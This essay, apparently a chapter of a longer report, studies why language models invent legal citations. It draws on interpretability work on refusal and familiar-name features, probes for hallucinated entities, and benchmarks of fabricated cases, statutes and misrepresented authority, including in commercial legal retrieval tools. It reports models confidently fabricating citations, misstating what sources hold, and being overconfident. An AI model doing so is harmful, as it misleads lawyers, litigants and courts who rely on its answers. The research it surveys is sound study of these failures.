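A model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which later layers use. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries, called features, in a large dictionary of patterns. Many features each become active on one recognisable kind of text.

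Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model can recall facts about a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse, and kept the features that did well on all four types of name. One is active on "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on "Wilson Brown" and *20 Angry Men*, a player and a film that do not exist.

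To test whether these features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues altered them and put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question, and it even declined to discuss a famous basketball player. Turning up the "known" feature made refusals slightly rarer, and the model made up facts about Wilson Brown. Removing the "unknown" feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

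The features came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals that the chat model had learned in post-training. This suggests that post-training connected refusal to a signal the model already contained, a link the statistical account depends on.

A defender of Bender and Koller could accept all this and reply that the signal may reflect only how often a string occurred in training, since *12 Angry Men* appears all over the web and *20 Angry Men* hardly anywhere. The octopus in their example could also notice that a message was unfamiliar without having seen a coconut. The experiment therefore shows that training on form can produce a usable signal of when a model lacks information, but not that the model connects a title with a film.

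### A default refusal that misfires

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models. Features that promote a refusal are active by default when a user asks a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because the name was unfamiliar. For Michael Jordan, the familiar-name features suppressed the refusal and the model answered correctly. When the researchers forced those features on for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random.

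The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had activated some of the familiar-name features, although the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers weakened those features, the model declined to name a paper. But they had to make large changes to get such effects, and turning on the unfamiliar-name features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. They think they have found only part of the mechanism.

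A plausible case name could cause the same fault. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* joins a surname to a real airline that appears often in text. If the airline's name activates the familiar-name features, they could suppress a refusal even though the model has no information about the case. In *Mata* the problem may have started earlier. Schwartz's request for case law mentioned familiar topics such as bankruptcy and limitation periods but no case, so there was no unfamiliar name to sustain a refusal. Once the model began to answer, it had to supply a case name itself. Both explanations are conjectures, and nobody appears to have traced this mechanism in a model writing legal citations.

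### Reading the signal from citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to a legal one in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes, simple formulas that turn a hidden state into a probability that the current token belongs to an invented detail. To get training examples, they had models write long answers, then had another model search the web and label each name, date and citation as supported or not. Five hundred of the prompts were about landmark American cases. The models mostly refused prompts about less famous cases, which suggests that the default refusal often works when the user names an obscure case.

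The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random invented detail a higher score than a random genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. On a test that mixed law with medicine, biography and academic references, the best probe for Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.93, against 0.74 for the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The probe caught 78% of invented details at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones. The labels were imperfect, since the labelling model missed about a fifth of the errors planted in a separate check.

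Asking the model directly worked much worse. When Obeso and colleagues asked it whether a sentence it had just written contained a hallucination, the AUC for long answers was only 0.58 to 0.68. Schwartz asked the same kind of question with "Is Varghese a real case". *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Dahl and colleagues, that models often lack reliable awareness of their own legal errors.

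A probe trained on one model worked nearly as well on text written by another, so its success does not show that a model knows when it is making things up. The probe may be detecting that a detail does not fit what the model learned in training.

Probes of this sort are better suited to detecting fabricated citations than misrepresented authority. When a brief cites the real *Rimstat* for a bankruptcy rule, the case exists and the rule may too, but the brief is wrong to attribute the rule to the case. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reliably cover such errors.

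Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, studied academic references in computer science, which have separate fields much as legal citations do. They trained a probe for each field of references written by one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each probe had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the same is true of legal citations, a probe that detects wrong page numbers may be useless for detecting invented case names.

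Chen and colleagues also identified and altered small groups of neurons (individual computing units) associated with errors in each field of a reference. The table shows the share of references in which a field was correct when they altered the neurons associated with that field.

| Field | Unchanged | Its neurons off | Its neurons at four times normal | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
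| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI (a digital identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching the neurons off improved accuracy for titles and authors, barely changed it for identifiers, and lowered it for years and venues. Amplifying them lowered accuracy in every field, but amplifying the title neurons also severely reduced accuracy in the other four, which looks like general damage. The evidence that these neurons cause invented citations is much weaker than the probe evidence that errors leave a trace in the model.

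### Why models invent despite the signal

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly ten open models leaned towards answering over abstaining just before each reply began. They took the highest score the model gave to any token that would start an answer and subtracted the highest score for any token that would start an abstention, such as "I don't know". When this margin was positive, the model was about to answer. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions those were, but it was still positive for 27% of them on average.

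The decision to answer or abstain depended on a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components that push towards answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that push towards abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Moderately strengthening the components that push towards abstaining cut unsupported answers from about 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to about 42%. A small network trained to read both groups cut needless abstentions to 13% and made the right choice 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the margin alone.

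This is the best evidence that developers can train a model to abstain using signals already inside it. However, Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no available answer in their tests. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as which page *Fishman* begins on.

The wording of a question matters too. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 terms and names, including mock legal terms such as "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius". Six models failed to abstain 16% of the time when asked whether such things existed, and 33% of the time when asked what they meant, which presupposes that they exist. Schwartz's requests also presupposed that what he asked about existed.

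Developers may not need to look inside a model to find most of this information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added hidden states to the combined evidence from a model's output, which raised the AUC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) also warns that most successful explanations of models' internal workings come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, unlike the work of writing a legal brief.

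Using the signal to stop wrong answers also stops some correct ones. In one of Obeso and colleagues' tests, a system stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. Wrong answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 9%, and correct answers fell from 21% to 10%. They consider this tradeoff impractical for general use, but a lawyer who can look up a missing case might reasonably accept it.

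### From the bar exam to the Riemann hypothesis

Models' abilities are also evidence about whether they merely recombine words. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test that most American states use. Eric Martínez disputed the ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) because it compared GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 ranked at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays, he placed it at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

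Even the lower figures amount to a pass. But answering exam questions is a different skill from citing sources, as *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) shows. A law graduate checked every law and precedent that three older models mentioned in their essays. With no worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 mentioned 681, of which 35% were false, and GPT-4o mentioned 103, of which 12% were false.

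Late 2026 brought much stronger evidence of ability than an exam. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

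A checker can make an unreliable writer look far better. Suppose a model gets each line of a 76,000-line proof right 99% of the time. Without a checker, its chance of producing a flawless proof is 0.99 to the power of 76,000, or about one in 10^332. If a checker rejects each bad line as it appears, the model can finish the proof in about 77,000 attempts at single lines.

But the checker only tests the steps it is given. Random text would keep failing, so the model has to propose good steps often enough for the search to succeed. The mathematician Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) discusses a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture in algebra, found with the model Fable. Tao noted that it was very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Systems that can do this are not "haphazardly stitching together" words.

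Critics have two good replies. First, Lean accepts or rejects a proof by its form alone, so mathematics may be the subject in which a system can get furthest without connecting words to the world. Second, Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to a model trained on the results of such checks. The proofs show that models can do more than repeat or rearrange their training text, but not that they understand what it is to owe someone an indemnity.

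Law has checks for fabricated citations and false quotations, but not for misrepresented authority, and even judges may disagree about whether a brief has misrepresented an authority. If a brief contains twenty citations and each is 99% likely to be sound, there is an 18% chance that at least one is unsound.

### Words that refer through chains of use

One philosophical reply to the critics is that a model's words can refer to things in the world even if the model has had no contact with them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They also imagine Luke, a student who has just read the same sentence in a short article and sends it in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved that arithmetic is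 incomplete.

Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is wrong, so that belief cannot connect his word "Peano" to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the connection comes from the word's history, because Luke picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. People also defer to experts, so someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to mean elms. This view, called externalism, weakens the argument that models have only form, because the words in their training text already have such histories.

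The reply is especially strong in law because a legal citation refers to a text, which a model may have processed in training, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus had never seen a coconut. Citations also have unusually clear histories. A court issues a decision under a name, a publisher assigns it a volume and page, and later lawyers defer to that record much as ordinary speakers defer to tree experts. A decision's binding force comes from the court's authority rather than the decision's wording, but lawyers also learn about that authority mostly by reading.

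Externalism also explains why some false citations are false rather than meaningless. *Varghese* cites a "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines" with the wrong court and year. The name still has a history leading to the real *Zicherman*, so *Varghese* arguably makes false claims about a real case, as Luke does about Peano. Many invented references may be like this. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 89% of the false academic citations it studied were close to real publications and only 6% resembled none.

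No court ever issued a decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that a model's words get their reference from a causal chain back to an original use. "China Southern Airlines" has such a chain, but the full case name leads back only to ChatGPT's output. A lawyer reading the case name cannot tell the difference, because the history that gives a name its reference does not appear on the page.

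Critics can answer that referring to something also requires intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reject the demanding version of this view, which requires a speaker to have a correct description of the thing in mind, because Luke refers without one. They take more seriously the requirement that a speaker at least implicitly intend to use a word as the community does. They leave open whether models can have that intention, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

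Mik objects instead that generating text is not the same as using language. She rejects the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without imitating birds, because planes can certainly fly, while it is doubtful that models can use language. That reply was easier to make before models proved major theorems. Critics have a better argument about accountability. Luke can be asked where he read about Peano, and can withdraw the claim or lose credibility over it. Nobody is accountable in this way for a model's sentence until a lawyer signs it.

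This answer no longer depends on the model's words being meaningless. Even if the externalists are right, that would be no reason to believe what a model writes. On their view, words refer easily, and Luke's sentence refers to Peano even though it is wrong about him.

### Understanding and warrant

Critics often confuse the claim that models understand nothing with the claim that their assertions carry no warrant of truth, meaning that a model's assertion is not in itself a good enough reason to rely on what it asserts. These claims are separate, because a person can understand a subject thoroughly and still be unreliable about it, and a telephone directory can be reliable without understanding anything.

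The evidence weakens the claim that language models understand nothing. The familiar-name features alone would not weaken it, since they might only track how often names occur. Models' original proofs are much harder to explain without crediting the models with some grasp of mathematical structure. How far this grasp extends to legal concepts is still uncertain, but it is no longer reasonable to assume by default that models have no grasp of them.

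The claim about warrant still holds. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Karpathy with another team's paper because it recognised his name, and models did little better than chance when judging their own long answers. Mathematicians relied on Lean to check the Riemann proof rather than taking Claude's word for it. Warrant does come in degrees, and a model's statement about a famous case is better evidence than its statement about an obscure one. But both statements appear in the same confident prose, and the reader usually can't see the signals inside the model that might distinguish them.

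## How often models invent law, and whether the rate is falling

Courts learn of an invented citation only when somebody notices it, so court records cannot be used to measure how often models produce them. To measure the rate, researchers have to ask models legal questions and check every answer. Most have tested models answering without looking up sources, as ChatGPT did for Schwartz.

### Questions about federal cases

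In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often language models invent law. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all now outdated. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of the federal courts and asked the models more than 800,000 questions of fourteen kinds about them. The easiest kind was whether a case existed, and the hardest was what it had decided.

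For nine of the fourteen kinds of question, the researchers had the correct answers to check the model against. No database records the answers to the other five, such as a case's central holding. The researchers asked each of those questions twice, with the randomness in the model's output turned up, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was wrong. This method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so the error rates for these five kinds are minimums.

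On the questions with known answers, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

| What GPT-4 had to supply | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | Trial courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court that decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Its citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| The author of the majority opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| A quotation from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| A case it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
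| Its central holding (minimum) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The 0% was easy to achieve because the question included the citation, and one reporter prints only Supreme Court decisions, so a citation to it identifies the court. GPT-4 did no better than chance when asked whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's ruling.

Across all models and questions, errors were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for trial courts. Among Supreme Court cases, most models' error rates fell sharply only for the most prominent tenth. The models did best on rulings from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest. These results roughly fit the singleton argument, since people write about famous cases over and over. The exception is that, among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally regard as the most influential.

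GPT-4's citation error rate also falls from the Supreme Court to the trial courts, when it would be expected to rise. Refusals may explain this, because Dahl and colleagues did not count a refusal as a hallucination. They report that refusals were rare overall, but one result is hard to explain without them. When asked to quote from a trial-court ruling, GPT-3.5 gave a false quotation 0% of the time, but this rose to 100% when three worked examples were added to the prompt. Adding examples could not have made it forget thousands of obscure rulings it had memorised, so it was presumably declining to answer until the examples showed that a quotation was expected.

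They also asked questions with false premises. GPT-4 described a dissent 69% of the time when asked about one that a Supreme Court justice had never written, and gave a year 53% of the time when asked when the court had overruled a case that still stood. Llama 2 almost never accepted either premise, but only because it rejected nearly everything, often by denying that a real case or justice existed. A test that uses only real cases has the opposite weakness, since a model can pass by always answering yes. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi and European data protection law, guards against this by including trap questions whose correct answer is that no provision exists.

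Dahl and colleagues measured each model's confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the model's main answer. All four models were overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four, but when it was wrong it was more likely than GPT-3.5 to repeat the same wrong answer, so a lawyer who checked an answer by asking again could be falsely reassured.

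### Eight generations of ChatGPT

Lawyers usually ask a chatbot to write something and rarely quiz it about random cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected real filings that contained invented citations, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default in the free version at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. In one prompt, a plaintiff who cannot afford the filing fee objects to a magistrate's recommendation against her. The prompt lists her reasons and includes the instruction to "cite relevant cases to support the objection".

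The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the reference belonged to a case with another name. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

Demir cites this experiment as evidence that the problem is not fading with newer models. That is fair for the period after mid-2024, though GPT-5.1's rate is still about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. The rise is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of the seven earlier models exaggerates the reversal somewhat, but p is still only 0.007 after multiplying by seven to correct for this. Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the trend will not correct itself as models improve, because eight free models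 from one company cannot support that forecast. The summary in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* more cautiously limits the finding to free and low-cost models.

The two studies' error rates, 58% and 6.57%, can't be read as a decline because the studies set different tasks and counted different errors. Both tested GPT-3.5, with very different results. When Dahl and colleagues named a case and asked for its citation, GPT-3.5 was wrong between 64% and 94% of the time, depending on the court and the prompt. About 25% of its citations were false in the documents it drafted for Liu and colleagues. A model drafting a document can choose cases it is able to cite correctly, and GPT-3.5 mostly chose landmarks, with a median of more than 500 later citations. The 58% also includes wrong judges, wrong courts and other errors that the drafting experiment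 did not count.

The measured rate of invented citations can depend more on the register that researchers check against than on the model. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) compares the same text from four systems against two snapshots of a national register, taken from the same source ten weeks apart. The measured rates were 15% to 21% with the first snapshot and 0.1% to 1.1% with the second, and the systems ranked in a different order. Liu and colleagues were therefore right to use Westlaw as well as CourtListener. In appeal briefs they gathered from before 2022, CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of 27,949 citations. A researcher who relied on it alone might have counted about 10% of the citations in ordinary human work as invented, more than GPT-5.1's overall rate.

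The drafting experiment does not count false quotations or misrepresented authority. *Varghese*'s citation of *Rimstat*, a real case, for a bankruptcy rule would therefore count as sound. The experiment also ends in late 2025, so it includes none of the 2026 models.

### More citations to check

A lower rate can still leave as many false citations, because newer models cite more cases per document. GPT-5.1 would match GPT-3.5's number of false citations if it cited 3.8 times as many cases (25 divided by 6.57). The table below uses the measured rates, but the citation counts and checking times are made up for illustration. It assumes three minutes to check each landmark case that GPT-3.5 cites and five for each of the more obscure cases that later models cite.

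| Model | Rate | Citations in the document | Expected false ones | Chance of at least one | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 8 | 2.0 | 90% | 24 minutes |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 16 | 0.2 | 18% | 80 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 30 | 2.0 | 87% | 150 minutes |

GPT-5.1's document has the same two false citations as GPT-3.5's but takes six times as long to check. The checker finds one about every 75 minutes instead of every 12, which makes it tempting to stop early. (The chance of at least one would be lower if errors cluster in a few documents.)

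Obscure cases take longer to check, partly because free databases lack many of them, so a failed search does not prove that a case is invented. The cases GPT-4o cited had themselves been cited a median of as few as 105 times, compared with 500 for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues accept that less famous cases may make better arguments. They also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, much as more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal.

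In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, law professors gave the essays that o3 wrote without worked examples an average of 29.8 out of 100, and GPT-4o's 16.2. But o3's essays averaged about eleven false mentions of laws and precedents each, compared with fewer than one for GPT-4o's, so they would have taken far more work to correct.

### Statutes and precedents

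In the Japanese study, three models wrote 189 essays under three kinds of prompt. Across all the essays, 295 of 441 mentions of precedents were false (66.9%), compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%). The researchers conclude that the models are less reliable on precedents than on statutes. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

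Two things probably contribute to this difference between statutes and decisions. Textbooks, commentaries and model answers repeat the main articles of a code many times, while few people outside the case may ever mention an ordinary decision, so under the singleton argument models should make more errors about decisions. A guess is also more likely to produce a real citation for a statute. If a code has a thousand articles, any number from 1 to 1,000 refers to a real article, though perhaps the wrong one, whereas a made-up date or docket number will rarely match a real decision.

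For a third of the essays, the researchers also supplied the text of the relevant statutory articles, so the models probably made fewer errors about statutes than they would have without it. Compared with prompts that had only worked examples, adding the text lowered the overall share of false mentions from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, but made little difference for GPT-4o.

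### Models with and without web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counted a model's claim as a failure if the cited source did not exist or did not support the claim. The researchers started conversations with legal questions, many in the style of the bar exam, continued each for three turns, and told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model then searched the web, opened the sources and checked a sample of up to 1,500 claims per model.

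| Model | Legal claims that failed, without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning on) | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% |

Web search helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, whose small increase in failures could be chance. Either way, about a third of the claims failed. The researchers separated failed references from unsupported claims only for questions about scientific papers. Search reduced failed references from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 39% to 7% for Claude. Claims that the cited source did not support fell proportionally less, from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2 and from 84% to 30% for Claude. In every subject, unsupported claims were far more common than failed references. If the same is true of law, a model that can search the web will mostly cite real sources but often get their contents wrong.

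Newer and larger models did better. With reasoning off, GPT-5 failed on 52.8% of legal claims and GPT-5.2 on 46.4%. Turning reasoning on reduced GPT-5.2's rate to 28.8% at the low setting and 25.7% at the high one, though medium was worse than low. Claude's rate barely changed with the reasoning setting. A model that reasons more also writes longer answers with more references, which gives it more chances to be wrong.

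Longer conversations made legal answers worse. Fan and colleagues think this is because a model builds on its own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers appeared again in later ones. Schwartz would have had the same problem, because each time he asked ChatGPT for more cases, it had already invented some.

In a separate test outside law, the researchers asked models about invented papers and artworks and about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that a little-known item appears in the training data just often enough to prompt a guess. This fits the finding that unfamiliar names trigger refusals in some models. It also suggests that the risk is greatest for real but obscure cases, which GPT-4o and later models cite more often.

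### The models of late 2026

In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) tested 33 current models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. In one part of the test, the models answered from memory, and the researchers looked up every statute section the models cited.

| Model | Sections cited | Sections that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6,157 | 0 |
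| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,940 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3,692 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,995 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4,489 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of their citations. Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157, but its true rate could still be about 1 in 2,000, because a model with that rate would produce that many citations without an error about 5% of the time. Even so, for this one kind of error, the prediction that the problem will fade has come true in the strongest models. This result counts against the stochastic-parrot critics, who expected models to keep inventing legal authorities however large they grew.

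The smaller open models show no such improvement. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53% of the sections it cited, and several others invented more than 20%. One model given further training on legal text still invented 11.1%, compared with 14.9% for the model it was based on.

A model can pass this test by guessing, because a guessed section number often exists. Across all 33 models, 82% of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, and only 18% cited a nonexistent section of a real law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used a stricter measure, scoring from 0 to 1 how well the cited sections matched those the court relied on. Answering from memory, the models from the large providers mostly scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Some mismatches are harmless, since a section can be relevant even if the court did not mention it. Still, models that almost never invent a section often cite different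 sections from the court.

Nobody seems to have published an equally large count of invented case citations for these models, but the Japanese results suggest that the rate would be higher than for statutes. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models, without a database, on tasks built from 1,000 American opinions. On the tasks that depend most on recalling cases, 20 of the models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. The paper's definition of misleading also covers real cases that overlap too little with those the court cited, so this figure is not a rate of invention. The results do show that models working from memory are poor at finding the authorities a court used, and neither larger size nor training on legal text helped much.

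The problem is declining unevenly. The best models have almost stopped inventing statutes. Invented case citations became much rarer between 2023 and 2024, then more common again in the free models that Liu and colleagues tested. In early 2026, models still often made claims that their cited sources did not support, with or without web search.

The people least able to check citations may also benefit least from improvements in models. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks measure models at their best, because lawyers have already picked out the relevant facts and framed the question. A self-represented litigant may bury the decisive fact, leave it out, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. Lou and Shin infer that such prompts will produce more invented law. The false-premise results make this plausible, but Lou and Shin's own small experiment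 used multiple-choice questions and did not count citations. They also point to evidence that training models to reason makes them less likely to abstain, whereas Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning on. The drafting experiment does not settle the question either, because although its prompts came from real filings, the published examples set out the facts in numbered lists. GPT-5.1 might well do worse with a litigant's own account.

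## Whether retrieval from legal databases prevents the errors

Steven Schwartz mistook ChatGPT for a search engine. Legal publishers now sell chatbots that are closer to one, because they search a database of real decisions before writing. Giving models the documents helps, as expected if they invent citations because they have to reconstruct references from memory. But the search may still find the wrong document, or the model may misreport what a document says.

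### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, a retrieval product splits the documents in its database into passages, often a few hundred words long, because whole opinions are too long to search and supply efficiently. A passage from the middle of an opinion may therefore not show that it belongs to a dissent, summarises a party's argument or describes a trial ruling that the appeals court goes on to reverse. The databases now also contain judges' opinions about invented citations. UNC Law Library describes a note that Westlaw places near the top of these opinions, warning that the citations are unverified and probably came from AI tools. A passage from further down could include an invented case such as *Varghese* without the warning.

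Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. It does the same to the question. The product then scores the passages by how closely they match the question, often using keywords as well, and keeps the best. In the made-up example below, the three numbers stand for how much a text concerns bankruptcy, time limits and air-travel treaties. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have such plain meanings.

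| Text | Vector | Dot product with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: does an airline's bankruptcy pause the Montreal Convention's time limit? | (0.7, 0.6, 0.4) | |
| Decision that bankruptcy paused the time limit in a contract dispute | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.92 |
| Decision that nothing can pause the Convention's time limit | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.68 |

The contract decision scores higher, although only the treaty decision answers the question. If the product keeps just a few passages, the treaty decision may not be among them.

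Commercial products have made this kind of mistake. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe asking LexisNexis's chatbot, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It gave them *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. They think the search matched the word "judge" and the name of the plaintiff, William Luther. When they asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, the product relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

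Similarity to a question also doesn't show that a case is authoritative. An overruled case may match the question as well as the case that overruled it, and a ruling from the wrong state may match as well as one from the right state. A product can use a citator to remove overruled cases, but it may still take the old rule from a later case that describes it. In one answer about abortion laws, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it linked to was still good law and had a favourable symbol in the citator, but the product had relied on that case's description of an overruled one.

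The software puts the chosen passages into the prompt with the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model can then copy a citation instead of reconstructing it. It may still rely more on its training than on the passages. Magesh and colleagues suggest this is especially likely when a passage states an exception and the training text mostly repeated the general rule.

After retrieval, the model still writes by next-token prediction, and nothing in that procedure stops it from claiming more than the retrieved passages support. For example, Westlaw's chatbot, AI-Assisted Research, described *Bragg v. Linden Research* as a ruling that recognised players' rights in things they created in the online game Second Life. In the passage it cited, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game.

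Finally, the product attaches citations, either as the model writes or in a separate pass afterwards. A separate pass may attach a case on the right subject that does not support the sentence, or leave out the citation a reader most needs. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's chatbot state rules from overruled cases without naming the cases, and they suspect the software suppressed citations to any case with a red flag. A lawyer checking such an answer would have no citation to look up for the claim most likely to be wrong.

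### The promise of "hallucination-free" citations

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, promised that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw at Thomson Reuters, said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

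LexisNexis's wording is defensible if its promise applies only to "linked" citations, since a product can hardly link to a case that its database does not contain. The company later wrote that its "promise is not perfection", only that the linked citations would be free of hallucination. Under this reading, the promise covers fabricated citations but not the other two errors. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could keep such a promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

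The study used a broader definition, counting an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was "misgrounded", meaning that the source cited for a key claim did not support it or did not apply. A correct answer could therefore count as a hallucination. The study's example is a statement that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

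The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice books, and 70 concerned law that varied by place or had changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels. The researchers preregistered the questions in March 2024, putting them on public record before running the test, so they could not later pick out the ones that made the products look bad.

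The researchers put each question to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products and graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had seen only the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

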